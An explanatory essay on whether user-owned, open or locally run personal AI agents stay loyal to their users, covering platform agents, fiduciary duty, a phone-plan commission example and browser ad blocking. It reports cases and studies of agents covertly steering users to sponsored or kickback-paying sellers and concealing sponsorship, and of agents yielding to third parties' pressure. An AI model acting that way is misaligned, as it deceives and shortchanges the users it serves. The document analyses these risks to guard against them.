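# User-owned, open and locally run AI agents as a route to loyalty

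## What do ownership, control and loyalty mean for a personal AI agent?

A personal AI agent uses a language model to take actions for one person, such as answering mail, booking travel, filling in forms and buying things. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. On its own it produces only text, which is all a chatbot does. In *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, Shivam gives the example of an agent helping someone prepare for a business trip. The agent checks the flight confirmations in the person's mail, looks for gaps in the calendar, researches transport and draws up a schedule, so the person never has to move between the apps.

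Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in September 2026. OpenAI followed later that month with agents called dots, and Google offers Gemini Spark. All of these run on the companies' own servers. Some people assemble an agent themselves. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten about. He is building an agent that scans barcodes and tracks expiry dates. Other parts of the same set-up summarise his Gmail and send a vacuum cleaner to particular rooms. He uses OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent program.

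Some researchers and developers think the second route matters for more than tinkering, because they believe an agent will serve its user faithfully only if the user controls it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) contrasts platform agents, which a platform company (or a company that wants to become one) controls and designs to act in the company's interests, with agent advocates, which the user controls and which act only for the user. It is hard to judge whether control brings faithfulness when "my own agent" can mean a program on a laptop, a downloaded model, a folder of notes or a monthly subscription.

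### What an agent consists of

Davide (2026) describes every agent as one loop in *Own your AI agent*, the written version of a talk on building agents at home. The agent software, meaning the program around the model, sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the web" or "read a file". The model returns either an answer for the user or a request, in a fixed format, to run one of the tools with particular inputs. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request. The software can intervene at several points, for example by showing the user a proposed purchase and letting them change or drop it.

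The model that proposes an action is separate from the program that carries it out, and the two can run on different machines under different people's control. Whoever runs the model receives the conversation again each time the model is called.

For the question of who has power over an agent, it helps to split it into six layers.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them and a strong enough computer can run the model. OpenAI's dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). GPT-6 Astra is a hosted model, which means that it runs on a company's servers and users reach it over the internet. Meta, by contrast, has published the weights of a smaller model meant for people's own devices, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) includes sample instructions for running that model inside OpenClaw.

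Running a good AI model takes far more computing hardware than running the agent software that uses it. For the software, TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent*, a guide from August 2026, asks for a Linux machine with 4 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk. For the model, OpenClaw's *Local models*, a page of the project's documentation, recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or an equivalent set of graphics cards, at roughly $30,000, for "a comfortable agent loop".

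The agent software holds the instructions, passwords and tools. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a layer that coordinates a language model, outside services and stores of data. OpenClaw users can install "skills", packages that add new abilities, from an open marketplace. Outside developers write these, and *ASTELD* (2026) counts more than 40,000 entries by April 2026. So a program on the user's own machine may contain a lot of code written by strangers.

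OpenClaw stores its memory and personal data about the user as ordinary text files in a folder on the machine. According to its documentation, there is "no hidden state" beyond what is on the disk. An appendix to *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw inserts the contents of several of these files into the model's input on every turn, including one that holds the user's name, time zone and personal notes. If the model is hosted, its vendor receives all of that, so keeping the files locally does not give the user sole possession of the data.

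Davide also asks who owns an agent's search and other tools. His example is Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When Ollama added support for an open-weight model from OpenAI, it also added a built-in web search that stayed on unless users turned on "airplane mode". The search code was not open, so users could not see where their queries went. Davide suggests running the search tool SearXNG at home instead. It keeps no log of queries, though it still collects its results from Google and other providers.

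The last layer is the user's accounts with outside services, such as the bank, the mail provider and the shop. The outside firms control these accounts whatever the user does at home. Potter (2026), in *Who decides what an AI agent can do with your money*, reports that Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company, will let clients connect ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts in early 2027. Days earlier, three big banks had blocked AI agents. Payments also depend on outside firms. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026) describes the wallet that OpenAI launched in November. The card network issues a token in place of the card number, so the agent never receives the number, and the user approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

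### Who holds each layer

Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities. In a hosted assistant, such as Muse or a dot, a company runs nearly everything. With a self-hosted agent, the user runs the agent software on a machine they control, but the software may call a hosted model. A fully local agent runs both the software and the model on the user's own device. A cooperative, an organisation that its members own and govern together, could also run an agent on their behalf, though this is a design rather than an existing product.

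| Layer | Company's hosted assistant | Self-hosted agent, hosted model | Fully local agent | Agent run by a cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company, or a model maker it pays | The model's vendor | The user has a copy; the maker may set licence terms | The cooperative has a copy, or pays a vendor |
| Computing hardware | The company | The user (or a server the user rents) for the software; the vendor for the model | The user | The cooperative, or a cloud firm it rents from |
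| Agent software | The company | The user, plus authors of any add-ons | The user, plus authors of any add-ons | The cooperative |
| Memory and personal data | The company, with settings for the user | The user keeps the files; the vendor receives what each request contains | The user | The cooperative, under rules its members set |
| Search and tools | The company chooses; outside firms run many of them | The user chooses; outside firms run many of them | The user runs some; outside firms run the rest | The cooperative chooses; outside firms run many of them |
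| Accounts with outside services | The outside service; the user lets the company's agent in | The outside service; the user keeps the passwords or access keys | The outside service; the user keeps the passwords or access keys | The outside service; the member lets the cooperative's agent in |

Even in the fully local column, the user does not hold every layer. Holding a layer can also mean several things, so this section distinguishes ownership, control and loyalty.

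### Ownership, control and loyalty

Ownership is legal title or possession, which usually go together for a laptop but may not for model weights. A person who downloads a model possesses a copy, but the law on that copy is unsettled. The Open Source Initiative takes no position in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on whether copyright covers model parameters, and expects courts to clarify this over time. Makers attach licences anyway. Kapoor and colleagues think that Meta and Google would look unfavourably on agents that used their models to draw revenue away from their platforms, and that the licences will likely forbid it. A user could then have the file on disk without permission to use it for the purpose that makes an independent agent attractive.

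Control is the power to inspect, change, stop or replace something. A person can have some of these powers without the others. Shivam reports that Muse's users can review what the agent has done and revoke its access to an app. This gives them control over part of the agent, but they cannot change its underlying behavior, as the company can. In December OpenAI announced that its dots could use a wider set of models and were less likely to ask again for permission that the user had already given. Many users will welcome this, but OpenAI decided for all its customers when their agents should stop and ask.

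A loyal agent acts in the user's interest, within the task given, when someone else would gain if it did otherwise. This definition concerns the agent's conduct and doesn't require the software to have feelings or motives. The idea comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who are legally required to act for someone else's benefit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) states the duty as acting in the beneficiary's interests and not putting one's own interests or those of third parties ahead of them.

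*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the clearest example of disloyalty. A user asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and may never learn about the lower price. By the usual standards for AI systems, the agent was helpful and did no visible harm. A human agent who did this would have breached the legal duty of loyalty.

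The same paper cites a news report of a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Nobody had steered the bot toward that purchase for gain, so it was a mistake that a more capable model could have avoided. More capability would not help in the $450 case, because the agent did what the company wanted.

A disloyal agent may benefit someone other than the company behind it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers a conversational agent that favours an advertiser without the user's knowledge, and notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to such systems. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) looks at agents that talk to other people on the user's behalf. Those people may flatter or pressure the agent, or invent urgency, to get a concession. An agent could resist its maker's interests perfectly and still give in to a persuasive salesman.

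Researchers also define loyalty differently. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain for a person, counts an agent as loyal if it never binds the user to terms worse than the user's limit. It scores confidentiality, honesty, diligence and staying within authority separately. This is convenient for measurement, but an agent can count as loyal even after telling the seller how much the buyer is willing to pay. That leak is disloyal in ordinary usage and under the definition above, because the seller gains from it.

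Ownership, control and loyalty do not always go together in practice. A client does not own a lawyer and has only loose control over one, since the client can give instructions and dismiss the lawyer but cannot see what the lawyer is thinking. Yet Kapoor and colleagues use the lawyer as their example of a representative, an intermediary who acts for one side, unlike a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two. The threat of liability helps keep lawyers loyal, and Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalty.

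People can own a device without fully controlling it. The buyer of an iPhone owns it outright, but Apple decides which versions of the operating system the phone will install. Control is also possible without ownership, since someone who runs OpenClaw on a rented server can read the program's files, change its instructions or shut it down.

A user can possess a downloaded model and have a good deal of control over it, yet the model can still be disloyal. If the maker trained the model to favor the maker's own products, every copy has that bias, even though the user can run the file offline or delete it. The cause could even be well meant. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that pays more for a record player because the more expensive seller has pledged to end animal cruelty, a value the agent picked up in training. The claim that user control produces loyalty is therefore a causal claim that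 can be tested.

### Open is not always fully open, and self-hosted is not always local

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data or training code. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* gives DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code.

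The difference between open-weight and fully open models matters to a user who suspects that a model is biased in somebody's favour. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues that without the training code, outsiders cannot retrace how a model was built or find where a bias entered. A user can adjust an open-weight model with further training, but only by starting from the finished model. When volunteers checked several models against the Initiative's definition of open-source AI, those that passed included Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2. Those that failed included Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral, because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative's test is slightly looser than "fully open", since it lets developers provide a detailed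 description of data they cannot legally share, such as medical records.

Neither term implies anything about where a model runs. A locally run model runs on the user's own device, but many open-weight models run elsewhere. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, offers OpenClaw users both options in *Liberate your OpenClaw*. It recommends its own hosted service as the quickest way to get a capable agent, and llama.cpp, a program for running models at home, for users who want privacy and full local control.

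The same goes for "self-hosted", which misleads more people. TechRadar's guide opens with the complaint that ChatGPT Work and Microsoft Copilot pass a user's files and prompts through servers the user does not control. Yet its list of requirements for a private alternative includes an API key (a password that lets one program use another company's service) from a model vendor "such as OpenAI or Anthropic". An open-weight model on the reader's own machine appears after that, marked optional. A reader who follows the main path keeps the agent software and memory files on their own machine but still sends prompts to the model vendor.

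Other instructions also make it easy to use a hosted model. OpenClaw's guided set-up looks for models, keys and local programs that the user already has, so someone with a vendor's key can be running in minutes without downloading any weights. Even with Ollama, OpenClaw offers a choice between "Cloud + Local", "Local only" and a purely hosted service. The hardware advice gives most people a strong reason to choose the hosted option, so many who say they run their own agent are probably renting its model, though these instructions don't show how many.

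An agent can also use a mix of local and hosted models, and it is easy to end up with this arrangement without noticing. OpenClaw's guide to local models advises readers to "keep hosted models configured even when running local" as a fallback. One of its recommended set-ups uses a local model first and one of Anthropic's models if the local one fails. When the machine at home goes down, the agent keeps working but starts sending the user's requests, along with the personal notes that OpenClaw attaches to them, to Anthropic.

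## Why might an agent be loyal only if its user controls it?

People who argue for user-controlled agents usually reason that a company running an agent for other people gains when the agent steers them toward certain choices, and that users cannot see the steering. They argue that promises and disclosure do not stop it, because the company keeps both the motive and the power to steer. They conclude that taking the agent out of the company's hands removes the steering.

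The claims about motive, secrecy and weak promises support the view that user control is necessary, because nobody should count on an agent's loyalty without it. The claim that a company can't steer an agent once it loses control goes further, implying that user control is sufficient. Showing that a company can run a loyal agent would disprove only the first view, and showing that a user can end up running a disloyal one would disprove only the second.

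### Why platform companies would build most agents

Kapoor and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, starting with how platforms work now. Amazon and Google connect two sides, such as buyers and sellers, take a cut of their transactions, and set the terms on which they can meet. eBay, for example, forbids buyers and sellers from swapping contact details and looks for attempts to do so, which keeps them from dealing with each other elsewhere.

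An agent would give such a company much more influence over its users. Today's recommendation systems draw on statistics from billions of people but barely change any one person's behavior, as the low click rates on targeted ads suggest. An agent that handles someone's mail, shopping and calendar would know that person in detail. People can also avoid a platform's choices today by doing their own research, but they will do less of it once they hand their errands to an agent. Leaving also gets harder, because a new agent would have to relearn what the old one had learned over years.

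Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to be platform agents by default, for four reasons. New technology tends to reflect the economy it comes from, and platforms dominate the digital economy. Platforms already have users, who supply feedback and examples of how people carry out tasks. The platforms have also spent billions on training models and want a return. Finally, potential challengers such as OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves, and the incumbents buy up or undercut smaller challengers.

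The forecast has held up well on who builds agents. Muse, dots and Gemini Spark all come from platform companies or from a company that hopes to become one. But that does not show that these agents steer anyone.

### Does the company gain from steering?

Chintala co-founded PyTorch, software on which many AI systems run, and worked at Meta when he gave the talk *What does it take to build a personal, local, private AI Agent* (2025). In it, he imagines a shopping agent whose provider suddenly makes it buy only from sellers that pay kickbacks. The example closely resembles the $450 purchase that Riedl and Desai describe.

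Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, argue that a company can steer users without giving them openly bad advice. It can make its own service the default, make a competitor's slightly harder to use, or choose the most profitable option where the user left the choice open. Each step looks reasonable, but the small biases add up over a long task. They expect better models to make this steering more effective.

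Suppose a user asks an agent to choose between two phone plans. Plan A is worth $120 a year to the user. Plan B is worth $90 a year and pays the agent's operator a $50 commission. The operator could set the agent to score each plan by its value to the user plus *w* times the commission, where a *w* of zero makes the agent ignore the commission and a *w* of one makes it value a dollar for the operator as much as a dollar for the user.

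| Weight *w* | Score of plan A | Score of plan B (90 + 50*w*) | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 90 | A |
| 0.5 | 120 | 115 | A |
| 0.6 | 120 | 120 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 120 | 125 | B |
| 1 | 120 | 140 | B |

The agent picks B when 90 + 50*w* is greater than 120, which means *w* exceeds 0.6. More generally, the threshold is the gap in value to the user divided by the gap in commission. If plan B were worth $115 instead of $90, any weight above 0.1 would be enough. So steering a user takes the least bias when the options are nearly equally good, which is also when the user is least likely to notice.

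At a weight of 0.5 the agent still picks A and the user loses nothing, but there is still a conflict of interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* treats such a conflict as a breach of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. The example suggests why, since the user's good result depends on a number that the operator can change at any time.

Operators also have reasons to keep the weight low. If each customer is worth $200 to the operator and any who notice the steering leave, steering someone to plan B is profitable only if fewer than one customer in four notices. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that chooses between advertising and subscriptions. In the model, advertising can push the assistant toward a product that suits the user less well, but it also weakens trust, and users lose more from the interference when the assistant is better.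 A company could reasonably decide not to steer its paying subscribers. OpenAI has so far kept ads separate from ChatGPT's answers by showing them below the response, according to *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of tools that feed advertising to agents. That separation is harder to keep when an agent completes the purchase itself, because the user may never look at a page of answers.

In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) find the same mixed incentives in a real product. In April 2025 Amazon launched "Buy for Me", an agent in its app that buys things from other companies' websites. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Shoppers get more choice, while Amazon keeps them in its app and sees what they buy from its competitors.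 Genasci Smith and colleagues criticize Amazon for not telling users how it weighs its own products, margins and advertisers against users' interests, though they do not claim to have caught the agent favoring Amazon's advertisers.

The argument is therefore right that companies running agents often have a motive to steer users, but whether they do so depends on how they earn money and how likely they are to get caught.

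### Can users see it, and does telling them help?

Chintala attributes people's trust in free email to how easily they can predict it, because messages come in and replies go out. If the service began to answer mail on its own whenever its confidence was high, users would worry about the worst thing it might send. An agent's choices are even harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues point out that users rarely see the decisions that matter most, such as which options the agent considered, which it dropped and which provider it used by default. In the phone-plan example, the user sees a confirmation for plan B and nothing about plan A.

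*Ads for Agents* reviews earlier experiments in which models instructed to favor sponsors did so and could conceal the sponsorship. Users often failed to recognize ads in chatbot answers, even when the answers included a disclosure. The researchers wrote the ads and instructions themselves, so these studies show that hidden steering works but not whether companies are doing it.

Those results weaken the case for disclosure as a remedy. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure works only when a consumer has the time, attention and skill to assess it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. Companies also have a reason to avoid it. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising disclosure on a product that users had asked for lowered their trust in the AI. A company that admits to a commission may therefore lose trust that a rival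 keeps by not disclosing its own.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* gives a structural reason to doubt companies' promises, using the case of a developer that profits from keeping people engaged. The developer can correct a behavior that harms users, and the system's answers may improve. But it still profits from engagement and controls the features that affect users, so it makes its next decision under the same conflict of interest. Kapoor and colleagues raise a related concern about small firms that build user-centered agents on hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They consider this too fragile a foundation because the model makers could support such agents for years and then change strategy. This is a prediction based on how platforms have behaved, since companies have not run agents long enough to build a record of keeping or breaking promises.

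The best evidence that an agent can be loyal without its user controlling it comes from *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A thirty-token instruction typed by the user (a token is a word or part of a word) removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models, even though the user controlled nothing except their own message.

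The exception was harmful sponsored products, the one case the paper says policymakers should deal with. The remedy has other limits. The user has to suspect a problem and know what to type each time, which is awkward for an agent that works unsupervised. A prompt also can't bring back an option that the company's search has left out. Still, the result rules out the strongest version of the claim, that an agent can be loyal only if its user controls it. A better version is that a company can run a loyal agent, but without control or some other means of enforcement, the user has no assurance that it will stay loyal.

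### Does removing the company remove the steering?

If the user runs the agent software, the user decides how much weight the agent gives to other parties' interests, and the obvious choice is none. There is some evidence that this control matters. *Ads for Agents* reviews studies in which agents are less likely to choose an item labeled "Sponsored". This reluctance weakens when the agent is told in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request, that it works for a booking platform. Whoever writes the system prompt can influence the agent's choices, and a user who hosts the agent can write it.

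Now suppose the user's agent relies on a search service that never shows plan A. The agent compares plan B with a third plan worth $70, gives no weight to commissions, and picks B. The agent has been faithful, but the user is $30 a year worse off, just as if an operator had taken the kickback. The same thing happens if the search service lists plan A but the model underrates it by more than $30 because of something it learned in training.

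User control prevents an operator from steering the agent in the operator's favor. This isn't enough to make the agent loyal, because search results, tools and model weights can also steer it. Most defenders of user control know this, but they disagree about how much of the system the user has to control and who should supply the rest.

Kapoor and colleagues ask for less control than "user-controlled" suggests. Their agent advocates could run on local hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and they thought in 2025 that running capable agents entirely on a person's device would be infeasible for some time. They also assume that few people will build their own agents and that small companies will build them instead, using open models. Most users of an agent advocate would still have to trust a company, though one with fewer other interests.

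Zhang and colleagues go further and want an agent that is "fully owned and controlled by the user". It would run on the person's device, where it can draw on their calendar, notifications and activity across apps without sending all of that to a platform. They call a purely on-device agent insufficient, though, because a phone cannot hold every airline's current seats and prices. Their design splits the work:

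1. The agent on the device works out what the user wants and sends the cloud a short request containing only the necessary constraints.
2. The cloud service searches, then returns candidates with reasons that the device can check.
3. The device compares the candidates with the user's budget, calendar and private preferences, and makes the final choice.

In the phone-plan example, this design would catch a plan that breaks the user's budget, but it would not reveal plan A if the cloud never returned it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that, without safeguards, the agent's supplier becomes the next gatekeeper, because it sets the agent's defaults and decides which services the agent can find. They want users to be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences and to change suppliers without losing their stored memory. Two of the authors work at Huawei, which makes phones and would be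 well placed to supply such an agent. The paper also proposes that agents and platforms share revenue, to give platforms a reason to cooperate. If the agent's supplier kept part of that money, it would have an incentive like the $50 commission in the example.

Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, is concerned more with power than with commissions. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, objects that AI companies retire models their customers depend on and hide how their systems reason and manage memory. He would like people to run open-weight models on their own machines, each adapted to one person's voice and tastes. The adaptation matters to him economically, because if only he has the "Colin model", an employer who wants its help has to work with him. But he admits that the best open-weight models come from rich companies, many of them Chinese,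 and he worries that they will stop giving the models away as costs rise. He wants public money to pay for the models instead, though users would then depend on public funding.

In the essay *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025), a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposes an unusual variant, a model trained on one person's emails, chats and writing until it imitates that person's values and preferences. This is meant to reduce the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your goals instead of their own, because a good enough imitation would have no separate goals. When unsure, the model would ask the person and then train on the answer. Gwern also expects it to resist prompt injection better than a general assistant, since it would have no more reason to obey a stranger's message than the person would.

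*Guardian Angels* nevertheless warns against running the model at home. Relatives and thieves can get at a home computer, power and internet connections fail, and most people do not want to maintain a server. Gwern prefers tamper-proof machines in a data center, with attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from the hardware of which software it is running. A startup would operate them, with its founders holding most of the votes, and charge early customers about $1,000 a month. In this design, loyalty comes from the model's training, the subscription and the user's ability to check the software, not from owning the computer. Nobody has built this yet, and Gwern's prototype was still an experiment in the summer of 2026. Even a model that imitated its user perfectly would choose a worse plan if it never saw the better one, as the user would.

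### What Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose, and the objections they answer

Kapoor and colleagues do not expect user control to spread or to work unaided, so they propose three interventions.

One is a supply of capable models that platforms do not own. They want democratic governments to fund public AI models, because Meta, Google and the Chinese developers could withdraw or restrict theirs. They also want affordable computing power, since an open model is of little use to people who cannot run it.

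Their competition policy would stop platforms from shutting agents out. Regulators could forbid platforms to block agents from the ordinary screens people use, and might require them to offer authorized agents a direct connection. Users should also be able to take their data to another provider. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) later turned the point about access into a general principle that people should ordinarily be free to reach services through agents they have authorized. A platform would then have to justify restrictions by pointing to concrete or reasonably expected harm.

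The remaining intervention is shared infrastructure. Agents would carry credentials that certify their capabilities and link them to an accountable person or company. Open protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Clearinghouses would monitor transactions for fraud and collusion and give people a way to seek redress. Although a clearinghouse is also a go-between, Kapoor and colleagues think it would not become a new platform, because it would do one job and platforms gain their power by bundling many.

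Kapoor and colleagues answer several objections, with varying success. The most practical objection is that platform agents are more convenient. Platform companies have the data, engineers and security staff, and hundreds of millions of people already use their chatbots although alternatives exist. Kapoor and colleagues reply that platform agents and agent advocates lie at two ends of a spectrum, and that society should move as far toward advocates as it safely can. That is a good reason to build advocates, but it doesn't show that people will choose them.

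Critics can also say that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent follows its user's wishes. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and say research needs to give people more ways to control what agents do. This is a large concession, because an agent can make a mistake like the $31 eggs without any conflict of interest. Chintala describes an agent that buys a Tesla when asked to restock laundry detergent, and says that running the agent locally does not solve that problem.

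They raise a harder objection to their own proposal: a company building agent advocates faces the same pressure to profit as a platform, so it could start out serving its users and later betray them. They cite their three interventions in reply, but don't say exactly how these would keep such a company loyal. Open models probably help most, because customers who can take the model and their data elsewhere are harder to exploit. But this protection relies on customers' threat to leave, which is weaker if moving is a nuisance.

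Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to decentralize computing often failed. They think agents improve the odds because an agent can work around the network effects that tie people to platforms. It could gather posts from several social networks into one feed, or run a group chat across rival messaging services, without the platforms' help. But they also predict that platforms will restrict agent advocates however they can, so their case for better odds this time depends on regulators securing access for agents.

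Finally, agent advocates would do nothing to stop people using agents for fraud or cybercrime, and might even encourage it. Kapoor and colleagues respond that advocates address only the harms of platform agents, and that with suitable safeguards they would be a "pareto improvement", a change that helps some people and leaves nobody worse off. That claims too much, because a victim of someone else's badly supervised agent would be worse off, and Kapoor and colleagues also call a decentralized economy of agents riskier to govern.

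### Leaving the agent with the company and changing its duties

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose the main alternative to user control, in which companies keep control of agents but owe users a legal duty of loyalty. The duty would fall on developers, who train the underlying models, and on deployers, who offer the agents to users. It would not fall on the software, which has no legal personhood and no money to pay damages.

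The idea that an assistant should put its user first without belonging to them predates today's agents. *AI loyalty*, a 2020 paper by Aguirre and colleagues, defined loyal systems as those designed to minimize conflicts of interest, make them transparent and put users first. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to require this loyalty. They note that companies in healthcare and finance already combine duties to patients and clients with duties to shareholders. Existing agency law probably wouldn't cover AI companies because it requires the person represented to directly control the agent's actions, so Congress would have to create the duty.

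The brief sets out four obligations:

- Companies would disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They would not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
- They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
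- They would obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

In the phone plan example, the law would require the operator to disclose the $50 and would probably forbid it from choosing plan B to get the money. The law has a clear advantage over user control because it would protect people who never install anything. It would also cover the agents from large companies that most people are likely to use.

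It would be hard to enforce, however. Genasci Smith and colleagues say breaches are invisible by design and usually cost each person little. If an operator steered 100,000 customers to plan B, they would lose $3 million a year in total, but few would sue over $30 each. The brief therefore proposes measures beyond private lawsuits, including verifiable identities for agents and a requirement that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Its examples of reportable incidents include an agent booking a costly partner hotel, so the rule would rely on companies to report bookings they profited from.

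Kolt (2026), a legal scholar who co-wrote the agent-advocates paper, doubts conventional enforcement in general. Incentives, monitoring and penalties may not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. A court can ask a human broker why they recommended plan B, but for an agent, somebody would need records of the plans it considered and a way to test whether the commission changed its choice.

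The proposal is also deliberately narrow. It covers a developer or deployer only when an agent under its control acts for a user, only within the task delegated, and at first only in regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. An independent search service that left out plan A would owe the user nothing under the proposal. The maker of a downloaded model would probably owe nothing either, since the user would control the agent. The data rule is also weak because it lets companies use people's data for advertising or training with their informed consent, even though the brief argues that people lack the time and attention to make use of disclosures.

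Above all, the legal duty of loyalty does not exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues considered regulation as an alternative to agent advocates and thought comprehensive federal AI legislation in the United States highly unlikely. Congress had still not enacted any when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August 2026, and the closest proposal, the AI AGENT Act, was a discussion draft. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project is trying to develop practical standards for loyalty and disclosure that companies could adopt. Until a legislature acts, a person who wants more than a company's word has to rely on the parts of the agent they can control.

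## What do browsers and other "user agents" show about software that works for its user?

Technical documents have called the browser a "user agent" since the 1990s because it is meant to act for the reader, not the site. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, defines a user agent as any software that deals with outside websites on behalf of its user. Its examples include search engines, voice assistants and generative AI systems that perform actions on websites. Muse and OpenAI's dots would therefore count as user agents whenever they use a website for someone.

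A browser can put the reader's preferences ahead of the site designer's because it runs on the reader's machine. A website sends text, images and code, but the browser controls what happens to them, so the reader can enlarge the text or block the images. Browsers therefore provide about thirty years of evidence on software that runs on the user's machine and is supposed to serve the user.

### Blocking what a site wants to show

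Around 2000, many sites opened advertisements in new windows. The browsers Opera and Mozilla let people block these pop-ups, and Microsoft added a blocker to Internet Explorer in 2004. Browsers could do this without a site's consent by ignoring its instruction to open a window.

Ad blockers took the same idea further. Most are extensions, small programs that a user adds to the browser. When a page loads, its code instructs the browser to fetch dozens of files, many from advertising companies. The extension compares each file's address with a list, which volunteers often maintain, and cancels the requests that match.

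Browser makers later began to address tracking. A cookie is a small file that a site stores in the browser. An advertising company with content on thousands of sites can read its own cookie on each of them and piece together what a person has been reading. Safari and Firefox now restrict such cookies by default.

Businesses that lost money from ad blocking and tracking limits fought back. The German publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, which makes the extension Adblock Plus. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that ad blocking was not unfair competition, but a separate copyright claim was still in the courts in 2025. American advertising trade groups protested in an open letter when Apple limited tracking in Safari in 2017. When the W3C was drafting its privacy principles, the lobby group MOW (2022) devoted part of its response to what it called "reworking" the purpose of the user agent.

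None of these opponents could switch off a blocker on someone else's computer, but browser makers could, because an extension can do only what the browser allows. Google replaced the Chrome interface that had let extensions examine and block each request with their own code. Extensions now mostly give Chrome a list of rules in advance, which Chrome applies. Google said this improved security, privacy and performance. The change also stopped uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, from working in Chrome, where its developer now offers a less capable version. Firefox kept the old interface.

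Google has a similar conflict over cookies, because it sets Chrome's tracking rules and also runs the advertising business those rules affect. Shopifreaks' *Public Knowledge asks the appeals court to force a Chrome divestiture* (2026) describes a court brief in which Public Knowledge, a US consumer group, points to Google's 2025 decision not to block third-party cookies in Chrome after all. The brief doesn't prove that advertising revenue drove the decision, but a separate owner of Chrome would not have had that reason to make it.

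An extension's maker can have a conflict of interest too. Adblock Plus is open source, and people install it to avoid ads. But since 2011 it has let through ads that meet certain standards unless the user turns this off, and its maker, Eyeo, charges large companies for the service.

### Customers who state their own terms

Blocking lets a user refuse things, but it can't get a company to promise anything. Doc Searls, a technology writer, wanted customers to be able to do both. In 2006 he started ProjectVRM at Harvard to develop "vendor relationship management" tools, which would help customers deal with companies. Companies already had "customer relationship management" software to keep track of their customers.

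His book *The Intention Economy* (2012) describes a market in which sellers respond to what customers say they want, so they have less need to guess it from tracking data. Someone looking for a phone plan, for instance, could announce how much data they need, the most they will pay, and that no seller may keep their details afterward. Companies that accepted those terms would send offers. This could help when a search service never shows the best plan, since sellers would come to the customer. But an intermediary would have to pass the announcement on to sellers, and it could charge for access or leave some of them out.

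The part of this vision that has become a formal standard is IEEE 7012, nicknamed MyTerms. The IEEE is an engineering association that publishes technical standards, including the ones behind Wi-Fi. IEEE (2025) describes the standard as covering agreements between individuals and the websites, applications and AI agents they deal with. Normally the company writes the contract and the visitor clicks "accept". MyTerms reverses the roles:

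1. The person chooses one or more standard agreements from a list kept by a neutral body that is not a business.
2. The person's software points the website to those agreements.
3. The website accepts one of them or declines. According to Technormen's *Die Norm IEEE P7012* (2025), a catalog entry for the standard, haggling over the terms is outside its scope.
4. Both sides, or software acting for them, sign electronically and keep matching records that either can use in an audit or dispute.

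An AI agent could handle these steps for its user. In *MyTerms and the Great Online Privacy Re-boot*, hendersoni describes MyTerms as a protective layer around a person's data and AI agents.

The IEEE compares the agreements to Creative Commons licenses, which let artists choose in advance how others may use their work. The comparison makes MyTerms look stronger than it is. Artists have copyright, so anyone who wants to copy their work needs permission or a legal exception. Website visitors usually have no such leverage, and the site can turn them away.

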